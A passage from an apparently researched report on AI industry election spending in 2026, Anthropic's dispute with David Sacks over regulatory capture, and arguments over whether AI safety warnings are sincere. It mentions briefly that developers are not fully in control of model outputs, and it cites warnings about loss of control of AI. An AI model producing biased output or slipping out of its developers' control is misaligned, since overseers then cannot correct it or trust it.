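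The network has several parts, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Leading the Future itself collects most of the money. Think Big spends it on Democratic voters and American Mission on Republican ones. A third super PAC, Building the Future, appeared in October 2026 to back candidates who favour data centres. Build American AI, a nonprofit that need not disclose its donors, runs issue campaigns. The organisers copied this design from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and share a strategist with it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a huge fund, then using it to punish candidates who want rules the network opposes and reward possible allies in both parties.

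The group's main policy aim is a single federal framework that would override state AI laws, another route to preemption after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in July 2025. Vlasto denied that the group opposes state laws as such. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), he said it wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework" and supported New York's AI law in its final form. This programme is at least as open to the charge of regulatory capture as Anthropic's, because companies that would have to obey the state laws were paying to elect legislators who would replace those laws with lighter rules. Their reasons could still be sound, since fifty conflicting regimes would burden start-ups too.

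Leading the Future announced much more money than it reported to the Federal Election Commission. It told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, and in April 2026 it put the whole network's total above $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed lists $80.8 million in the network's super PACs for the whole election cycle. Nearly all of it came from Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and from Brockman and his wife, who together gave $25 million.

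Part of the difference is a second $25 million that Brockman withdrew after OpenAI staff objected (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Hashim and Irwin write for Transformer, an AI policy newsletter whose own coverage helped stir up those objections. Some of the rest may have gone to Build American AI, where outsiders cannot see it.

The network spent $37.6 million on elections, mostly to support candidates. It spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans, $10.6 million supporting Democrats, and the remaining $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, Alex Bores.

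### Anthropic's money and its critics

A rival network, Public First, formed a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight. The network has a Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, run by former congressman Brad Carson, and a Republican one, Defending Our Values, run by former congressman Chris Stewart. A third super PAC, also called Public First, supports candidates of both parties.

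Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action on 12 February 2026. It barred the group from spending the money on elections, and a spokesman told CNBC that the gift was for educating the public about AI policy. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) is therefore wrong. By the end of June, the group had raised $80 million from all its donors, and Anthropic had given nothing more, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). A second gift then brought Anthropic's total to $40 million, according to Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026).

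The restriction has limited practical effect because a donation for an organisation's educational work frees its other money for campaigns. Public First Action passed about $24 million to its super PACs. People at Anthropic also gave directly, without this restriction. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $1 million from Amodei and almost $2.2 million from five employees, including Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher.

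Some critics of money in politics see little difference between the two networks. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonpartisan group that wants tighter campaign finance law, grouped Anthropic with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz's founders in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). It calculated that AI companies and a few leading individuals had given more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits ahead of the midterms, and warned that such sums drown out everyone else. In her newsletter Citation Needed, the technology writer Molly White describes Public First as a group that "claims" to want stronger regulation, and notes the suspicion that Anthropic is backing policies good for its own business.

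This objection is a strong argument about process. A company that may have to obey a law should not have forty million dollars' worth of extra influence over public opinion of that law, whichever side it takes. The objection is much weaker as an argument about whether the law is good, and it applies equally to companies that want more duties for themselves and those that want fewer. Anthropic disclosed its gifts, which it was not legally required to do, although Public First Action keeps most of its other donors secret.

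The gifts prove that Anthropic spent heavily to influence regulation, but they can't show that it engineered the state laws of 2025, because they came after the accusation of regulatory capture and were partly a response to a larger fund on the other side. The two groups' aims were also closer than their advertising budgets suggest. Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress first passed a comprehensive federal law, and Vlasto also wanted a federal law. They disagreed mostly about how strict it should be and whether states should keep their own rules in the meantime.

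### The race against Alex Bores

The two networks fought most directly in Manhattan. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. When he ran to succeed Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th Congressional District, Leading the Future made him its first and most important target.

Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the bill's reporting duties and penalties before she signed it, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future accepted the weakened act but still opposed Bores, in large part because he had pushed for the stronger version, CNBC reported. His opponent Micah Lasher, another assembly member, had co-sponsored the bill and faced no comparable attack. This fits Kovacevich's view that the group wanted to warn politicians against leading a push for AI regulation without consulting the industry,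 since Lasher had supported a colleague's bill rather than led the effort.

Estimates of the money vary, but the side supporting Bores spent more by every count:

| Who counted | For Bores | Against Bores | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation Needed | $13.2 million | $8.2 million | The Public First and Leading the Future networks |
| Sledge | $21.3 million for both sides | | The same two networks |
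| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | All pro-safety super PACs, against Leading the Future |

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First spent about $15 million, somewhat more than Citation Needed's figure. Rogelberg's total is higher mainly because other safety groups also paid for advertising supporting Bores. In dollars, safety groups spent more supporting Bores, a safety advocate, than AI companies spent opposing him.

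Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores more for his earlier job at Palantir, whose software American immigration officers use, than for his AI bill. The association was damaging in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, but it was an odd choice of attack for this group because Lonsdale, one of its supporters, had co-founded Palantir. Bores had left the company years before and said he did so over its immigration work.

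Both networks routinely campaigned on subjects other than AI. Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big told Democrats in Utah that Ben McAdams had fought back against Trump's MAGA movement, while its sister group American Mission promoted Chris Gober to Texas Republicans as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs likewise ran ads that sounded friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience. None of the examples she describes mentions AI. Advertisers presumably choose whatever wins votes, so the practice is not scandalous in itself. But it makes election results a poor guide to what voters think of AI law, because many of them never heard the case for or against it.

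Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third. According to the public radio station WYSU (2026), the many ads seem mainly to have raised Bores's profile in a crowded field. Bores blamed "a handful of oligarchs" who had wanted to make an example of the race.

It is hard to credit Leading the Future with the outcome. Rogelberg reported that Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, more than the super PAC spent attacking his opponent. The group also did not gain an ally who favoured light regulation. Hashim and Irwin reported that Lasher told the "two big AI companies" on election night that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Public First also fell short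 of its goal. Kovacevich said it had hoped to boast of electing a vocal champion of AI regulation, but it did not get one despite spending more than its rival.

Deterrence remains the best argument that the attack was worthwhile for its funders. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a major purpose of these super PACs is to send a message to other candidates, and that the winning side would use its victories "as sort of a threat". This effect is hard to measure, because a politician who quietly drops a bill out of fear leaves no record of the reason. The visible evidence suggests that deterrence failed. Lasher kept his position, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that the result was no sign future candidates would shy away from AI safety.

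### What the spending totals count

Published totals for AI election money in 2026 range from $44 million to $250 million, largely because some count money raised and others count money spent. The totals also depend on the date. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported $55.5 million in spending on federal races in mid-August, and *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reported $79 million by the eve of the election.

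| Total | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $44 million | End of June | Spending on candidates by the two largest AI groups | CNBC |
| Over $50 million | Late June | Spending by all AI super PACs | Rogelberg |
| $55.5 million | Mid-August | Spending by AI PACs in federal races | Jenkins |
| $79 million | 3 November | Spending by AI PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | White |
| $107 million | Mid-August | Money that AI PACs had raised | Jenkins |
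| Over $180 million | Late September | Gifts from AI companies and leading individuals, including to nonprofits | Campaign Legal Center |
| Over $200 million | Early July | What the two largest groups said they had raised | CNBC |
| $250 million | 3 November | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

Bloomberg's post-election headline, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, gives another figure, well above White's $79 million. A broader count, such as one that included state races or issue advertising, could explain the difference.

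Spending totals for a single group also need care. Hashim and Irwin put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October, and Citation Needed's later total is $37.6 million. Koltai reports that the lead committee had paid out about $52 million, including $40 million to its affiliates Think Big and American Mission. Adding those transfers to the affiliates' later advertising spending counts the same dollars twice.

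### The November results

By early July, both networks had high win rates in the primaries. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported, 25 had won, two had not yet had their primaries, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost. Public First had won every race except Bores's.

These records show little, because the groups mostly chose candidates who were going to win anyway. A super PAC that supports 90 candidates in safe seats and 10 in close races could lose all 10 close races and still advertise a 90 percent success rate, although its money may have changed nothing. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports combined figures for AI and cryptocurrency groups, in which safe bets made up 61 percent of the contests they entered but received only 18 percent of their money, while competitive contests made up 26 percent and received 72 percent. It gives the example of Fairshake,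 which won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

A donation to a safe candidate may still buy the donor goodwill with a legislator who will be voting on AI bills for years. But it isn't evidence that voters approve of the donor's policies or that the money defeated anyone.

The close races went badly. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found on the morning after the vote that AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far, with $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the losing money was cryptocurrency's, though, including $64 million in the Ohio Senate race, so the combined figure says little about AI. The races with substantial AI money make a better test:

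| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, about $5 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost to Annie Andrews (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost to Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
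| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost to Shomari Figures (D) |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost to Abdul El-Sayed (D) |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost to Troy Jackson (D) |

Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules, and Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside both main networks. Leading the Future made its largest general election commitment in South Carolina. Its reported spending there ranges from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, probably because later counts include more filings. Stan reported that Andrews made the support a liability by calling her opponent "Data Center Darline".

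All six Republicans lost, whichever camp had supported or opposed them. Democrats did very well in the election and, the morning after, looked likely to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). A wave of that size would have defeated most Republicans in close races whatever the AI groups did. Public First's defeat in Alabama and victory in Colorado probably owe more to the wave than to either campaign. Hashim wants strong AI legislation, but judged that AI had not decided most people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

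Safety groups still had reasons to be pleased. Tomorrow Together, a new super PAC that supports candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres, won all six races it entered. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported this in *AISN #85* for the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on AI risk. But the wins came in a Democratic landslide, and Tomorrow Together's win rate calls for the same caution as Leading the Future's. Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear.

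Leading the Future had largely withdrawn from the contests it might have lost, so Public First overstated the election results when it called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan reported that Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent.

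The group's trouble had begun before the November election. It reported no new donations in the third quarter, and a spokesman for Conway said Conway regretted donating. Although it was formed to discourage AI regulation, the group also spent $200,000 to help re-elect Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

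## How Anthropic and its defenders answered

Anthropic answered Sacks within days, months before it put money into the 2026 campaign. Jack Clark replied in an interview, and Dario Amodei published a long statement a week after Sacks's post. A year later, the blogger Scott Alexander argued much more broadly that AI companies' warnings are not a commercial scheme of any kind.

### Clark's question and Hoffman's endorsement

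Clark called the attack "perplexing" and told Bloomberg that in many areas Anthropic was "extremely lined up with the admin". He also asked whether Sacks had "published an approach for what federal regulation of AI could look ...", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025).

The question was a good one, because the White House had backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws without any federal rules, and Trump did not ask his advisers for a federal bill until December. Clark said Anthropic would also have preferred a federal law, and had supported California's because Washington had failed to "get its act together". Someone who thinks AI needs almost no special rules could fairly answer that he has no obligation to draft a bill. Sacks was in a weaker position to say so because, by Clark's account, he was saying that federal regulation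 was necessary.

Reid Hoffman mostly vouched for Anthropic's character. Nolan reported that he grouped the company with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI as companies trying to deploy AI "the right way", and contrasted them with unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist". Elon Musk, whose company xAI was not on Hoffman's list, endorsed Sacks's angry reply with a single word. Hoffman's post did not address compliance costs or California's law, and he was not neutral, since his firm has a stake in Anthropic. His support may not have helped much, because Sacks was complaining that Anthropic behaved like a political opponent, and its most prominent defender was now a leading Democratic donor.

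### Amodei's statement

On 21 October, Amodei (2025) published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* to correct what he called "inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policy stances", but he did not name Sacks.

Amodei began by saying he strongly agreed with Vice President Vance, who had recently called for as many helpful uses of AI as possible, in medicine for example, and as few harmful ones. He then listed the company's work with the government. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Pentagon, had awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement in July. Federal agencies could get Claude for $1, and some used it on classified networks. Amodei had attended an energy summit with Trump, and former senior Trump officials sat on an Anthropic advisory council.

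Amodei added that Anthropic had publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan, the administration's national AI strategy. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* had welcomed the plan's support for data centres and safety testing, but it had also called strict export controls and transparency standards "crucial next steps". Amodei did not mention those reservations when discussing the plan, although he returned to both subjects later in his statement.

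On the state moratorium, Amodei wrote that Anthropic and many others had "respectfully disagreed with a single proposed amendment" to Trump's tax and spending bill. This understates the disagreement, because the House had passed the moratorium as part of the bill itself, and an amendment later removed it. Amodei opposed the moratorium because, as he accurately noted, it would have blocked state action "without offering a federal alternative".

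He then granted part of Sacks's case, writing that Anthropic had long preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws and that he had proposed such a standard months earlier. But he argued that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, so the company had supported SB 53, California's transparency law. He said the law's $500 million revenue threshold protected start-ups and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the threshold.

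Anthropic's request to exempt smaller companies is the best evidence in the statement, because a company that wanted to burden its small rivals would be unlikely to ask the state to excuse them. Its accusers can still reply that Anthropic has most reason to fear rivals that are already above the size threshold or likely to pass it soon.

Amodei's other argument about start-ups is weaker. He wrote that tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". This reasonably answers Sacks's accusation that the company was damaging the whole "startup ecosystem", but it does not answer the narrower charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic has a commercial reason to protect start-ups that pay to build products on Claude, but that reason does not extend to start-ups that compete with it by training their own frontier models.

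On China, Amodei argued that selling American chips to Chinese data centres was a far greater danger than one state law that bound only the largest companies. He pointed out that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell AI services to companies under Chinese control. The law's exemption for small companies does not support his argument, because the large labs are the ones competing with China. A stronger argument would have been that SB 53 does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

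Amodei last answered the accusation of political bias. He cited a January study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less biased than most of its major rivals. He also cited a Stanford study in which users perceived more bias in many other companies' models. If the studies are sound, they are a good answer to Sacks's talk of "Woke AI", but they are irrelevant to the charge of regulatory capture.

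### Reassurance or retreat

Amodei barely addressed Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was "fear-mongering", and he did not mention Clark's essay. He wrote of "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" and of the technology's high stakes, but he did not say that AI might cause a catastrophe or that people ought to be afraid of it. He came closest to Clark's argument in the passage on political bias, where he excused the occasional slanted answer by writing that developers "are never fully in control of their outputs". Clark had given much the same fact as a reason for fear.

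Amodei instead stressed closeness to the administration. He closed with another remark of Vance's, that AI will probably both help and hurt people, and wrote that it "perfectly captures our view". A month earlier, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025) had described a company that stood out from its competitors by its public distance from Trump. 404 Media took the statement as an attempt to satisfy the White House, and remarked that Amodei never explained why he needed to affirm positions so obvious for the head of an American AI company. In early December he was in Washington to meet Trump officials and senators from both parties. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) presented the trip as an effort to mend relations.

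Amodei withdrew no policy in the statement, but he retreated somewhat in his choice of subject. He defended Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium, its support for SB 53 and its position on chips, all of which had annoyed the White House or its allies. Yet while the country's attention was on Anthropic's fears about AI, he wrote mostly about how much the company had in common with people who thought those fears exaggerated. This can be read as simple reassurance, since a company accused of being a political enemy has good reason to list its government contracts.

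### Whether only the companies are afraid

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, took up the question that Amodei had avoided. He was writing after a new round of warnings from AI companies, including Amodei's call for the leading labs to slow down together. Cynics had said the companies issued such warnings to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or, in the most popular version, to get the government to entrust AI only to a few large firms. Alexander thinks all of these explanations are "clearly false" and gives three reasons.

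The first is that experts with no stake in the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. It asked them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". More than half put it at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent said safety research should have more priority. Someone who answers 10 percent thinks humanity will probably avoid this outcome, but that is still a very high risk for a disaster of that size.

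The result seems to show rising concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median answer to the same basic question was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents in that year's survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. Alexander does not say which wording produced his 2024 figure, so this difference may explain part of the apparent rise. However, a newer survey also suggests rising concern. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

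A sceptic might suspect that worried people are more likely to answer such surveys, and who answers can greatly affect the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk* reports that the audience at the Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before the event started, about three times the researchers' figure.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote to explain the survey's methods, answers this suspicion with data from 2023. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15 percent replied. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid participants so that the replies would not come only from enthusiasts. The most convincing evidence is that respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent. The medians for industry and university researchers were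 both at least 5 percent, which is roughly what Alexander's argument needs, although the two may differ.

None of this makes the numbers good forecasts. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that they aren't based on data. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled AI researchers have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, so a respondent may know a lot about training models but little about extinction risk. Grace herself treats the answers as rough guesses. These objections are serious for anyone who wants to know how likely extinction is, but they matter less for judging the corporate-plot theory, because a survey can show that people outside the companies share the fear whether or not it is justified.

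Alexander also cites individuals, saying that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company when they began warning the public in 2023. This is generous in Hinton's case, since he had only just left Google. Yann LeCun, who shares the credit for deep learning with them, is not worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, which counts against the idea that commercial interest always favours alarm.

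People who gave up money to speak are more credible. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to start a safety nonprofit, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

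Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted that warning, rejected the charge of invented fear. He wrote that the fear inside the companies is "not a marketing stunt", in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He added that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private, to sound sensible. If he is right, the companies were understating their fear in public, the opposite of what Sacks alleged. Coxon was attacking Anthropic at the time and had no obvious reason to flatter it.

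The accusers have a good reply to all this from their own theory. In Bruce Yandle's account, the bootleggers who profit from a regulation need Baptists who support it on moral grounds. A company hoping to profit from AI regulation would do best if independent experts sincerely demanded it, so the existence of those experts cannot show that the company is not profiting. But it does show that Anthropic did not have to create the fear of AI, and it makes Sacks's description of the company as "principally responsible" for state AI laws harder to believe.

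### What Amodei said before he had a company

Alexander's second argument is that the leaders who now give these warnings gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies to enrich. Amodei's record begins on 27 October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and joined a strategy discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's summary (2014) lists five participants, including the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky.

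Amodei plainly took the subject seriously, and nobody could have paid him to, but he is one of the doubters in the early part of the transcript that MIRI published. Yudkowsky's side thought developers would probably have to build safety into an AI system from the ground up. Amodei asked about systems that recognise images by methods nobody fully understands, and said he was sceptical that an AI built on them "would necessarily be dangerous". He did agree ("Right, clearly") when Yudkowsky said that an error in a system that rewrites itself could permanently distort its purpose.

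By 2017 Amodei was one of two people on the safety team at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 staff. Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, asked him why anyone should worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Amodei said he saw no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity. He did not think this was the likely outcome, but said people should take it seriously "as a tail risk", and compared his work to installing a fire alarm. He also said he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI".

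Amodei's warnings did change somewhat between 2017 and 2026. In 2017 he thought it perhaps more than 50 percent likely that the way to make AI safe would become clear as AGI approached, and he said he was not trying to slow progress down. He also told the blogger jefftk that year, in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), that the most valuable safety research was useful for present-day problems too. In 2026 he wanted the whole frontier of AI development to slow. His warnings became more urgent as his company became more valuable, which gives cynics a reason to doubt him. But AI also became vastly more capable over those nine years, and an honest person who had called the danger a tail risk in 2017 might well have become more frightened.

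Amodei was already hoping in 2017, when he had no company to protect, that AI organisations could cooperate and avoid a race. This counts against Sacks's 2026 claim that the labs' wish to slow down together was a bid to form a cartel, and it helps Amodei more than Alexander's general claim suggests. Alexander quotes a New Yorker report that Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of labs that might eventually work with an international body. According to Hedley, Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Brockman later became one of the largest donors to Leading the Future.

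This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fear to sell a product or handicap competitors. It is much weaker evidence about the rules he favours now, since a sincere founder can still prefer rules that suit his company. Alexander unintentionally gives an example when he says that Amodei, while at OpenAI, constantly insisted that its work was too dangerous to release. This is evidence that he was sincere, since he was arguing with colleagues rather than performing for the public. But the same belief also suits a business that keeps its best models on its own servers and sells access to them.

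Other critics think sincere fear is itself the problem. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responds to a different essay by Alexander, who wants to keep open the option of careful labs racing ahead, building dangerous AI first and using their lead to make it safer. Vitalik accepts that people who hold this view mean well, but argues that their plan is in practice the same as that of openly domineering people who want to win the race, since both groups think that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys, and that they should therefore build it first. If he is right, proving that Amodei believes what he says will not reassure anyone who worries about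 how much power Anthropic will have.

### Whether the plot would make sense

Alexander's last argument is that corporate plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". There are good reasons to agree. A public that believed Anthropic's warnings might demand a ban on frontier models or a government takeover of the labs, and either would hurt the company far more than competition from start-ups. A firm that only wanted to burden its rivals could have lobbied quietly for technical rules. Anthropic instead made an enemy of the president's chief AI adviser, and the law it backed exempts small companies.

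Anthropic also had support from employees of other labs. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Signatories included Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki would have little reason to help Anthropic gain an advantage over OpenAI, so the statement counts against the accusation that this was the aim. It does little to rebut Sacks's allegation, two months later, that the leading labs were forming a cartel, since Pachocki would have more reason to join one.

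The accusers can also say that the warnings have not been bad for business. By Amodei's figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025, while the company was warning about its technology, though the warnings may have had nothing to do with that growth. Companies also adopt foolish strategies, so showing that a plan would be unwise does not show that nobody has tried it.

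*Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) criticised Anthropic from the other direction, arguing that its warnings required little sacrifice. It called the remedies Amodei proposed in September 2026 "relatively toothless" and found no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. If that is right, the scheme would not be dumb, since Anthropic could gain a reputation for candour without slowing down. But remedies too weak to restrain Anthropic would probably not keep many competitors out either. To argue both that the remedies are weak and that they shut out competitors, a critic would have to point to a rule that is cheap for a large lab and expensive for a small one, as Erick Erickson did when he objected to compulsory audits.

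## Two readings of what the attacks imply for self-governance

The argument over Anthropic's sincerity has mostly concerned the charge that it wants too much regulation. The attacks are also evidence about the opposite suspicion, the legitimization thesis, which holds that a visibly responsible lab makes self-governance look adequate and so weakens the case for binding rules. If Anthropic has that effect, opponents of AI regulation should welcome it, yet some of the most powerful attacked the company instead. Their attacks may be a good reason to drop the thesis, or the two may be easy to reconcile.

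### The attacks as evidence against the thesis

The first argument for dropping the thesis is that the people who would gain if it were true attacked Anthropic. If Anthropic's safety policy and published tests had persuaded legislators that voluntary rules were enough, the main winners would be the companies and investors who want as little AI law as possible, and they would have every reason to protect Anthropic's reputation. Yet David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, called the company a fear-monger, and investors set up a super PAC with more than $100 million to fight a movement that included it. This suggests that they saw Anthropic as an obstacle to an unregulated industry rather than as cover for one.

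The critics were also well placed to judge whether Anthropic's support for regulation was sincere. Voters know a lab mostly through its public statements, but White House advisers and rival lobbyists have a better chance of learning what it asks for in private. If Anthropic had been quietly working against the laws it praised, the people who wanted those laws stopped would probably have been among the first to find out, and they would have had little reason to attack a company that was helping them.

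The spending is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Leading the Future spent most of its money supporting candidates, and the only one it opposed was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman. Criticizing Anthropic on X costs nothing. So opponents of regulation have shown that they will pay to stop laws like the one Bores wrote, but not that they will pay much to damage Anthropic's reputation.

A more serious difficulty is that the attackers objected to only part of what Anthropic does. When Dario Amodei proposed that the leading labs slow down together, Sacks objected to the regulatory framework and the antitrust exemption, but not to voluntary restraint, which according to the legitimization thesis is what helps the industry avoid regulation. Anthropic's opponents mostly left its safety policy alone and attacked its warnings and its support for statutes. An investor who wanted no AI law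 would want Anthropic to keep the policy and give up the lobbying, and public hostility is one way to push it to do so.

### How the thesis could survive

The attackers may have misjudged their interests. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026, AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation agenda were calling his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed. Ron Conway came to regret his donation to Leading the Future. These people made mistakes about politics, but the thesis requires them to have made a different mistake, failing to notice a benefit they already had. They could easily have missed it. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in public, but a bill that fails because legislators felt reassured looks much like a bill that fails for any other reason.

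Hostility can also make a lab more believable, since someone who distrusts the AI industry or the Trump administration may take Sacks's anger as a sign that Anthropic is as responsible as it says it is. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) described Anthropic as the odd one out in nearly every policy dispute and still the most valuable start-up in the world. In November it raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The attacks did not ruin Anthropic, but these figures are little evidence of whether the attacks made anyone trust it more, since people can buy Claude because it is useful and the shares because they expect a profit.

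AI companies may not need public trust to govern themselves. An essay in The New Republic argued that Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI present themselves as having special knowledge of a power that nobody else understands, which would mean nobody else could know how to regulate it. A legislator who believed this might dislike both men and still leave the rules to them. Sacks's accusation of fear-mongering doesn't give that legislator independent expertise.

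The attacks could weaken the case for law more directly, by persuading people that AI safety laws serve Anthropic's business interests. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that someone with so much money at stake in AI deserves "a modicum of skepticism about his motivations" when he asks for aggressive regulation, which would probably entrench Anthropic. Reason (2025) made a similar argument after an interviewer told Amodei that some people call his warnings "safety theater". The magazine thought he equivocated and concluded that he seemed to be trying to keep Anthropic dominant. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, generalises the point with Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists. It argues that when moral campaigners and self-interested firms support the same rules, the result is the same as if the industry had lobbied for them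 directly.

That generalisation leaves out whatever harm the rules prevent. Still, if enough people accept it, Anthropic's support for a bill can be enough to make the bill's binding rules look corrupt. This mechanism differs from the one in the legitimization thesis, in which Anthropic's good behaviour makes voluntary rules look adequate. A safety advocate who cares only about whether laws pass has reason to worry about both.

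The accusation of regulatory capture can lead people to demand stricter and more independent law rather than less law. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, a New Republic article labelled "Regulatory capture", called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Sacks had said much the same, but Hanley and Rao wanted "real leadership" from Washington and offered a way to organise safety talks until it arrived. Whether the accusation usually leads to demands for stricter law depends on what its audience already thinks of government.

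### Karpf's case against self-regulation

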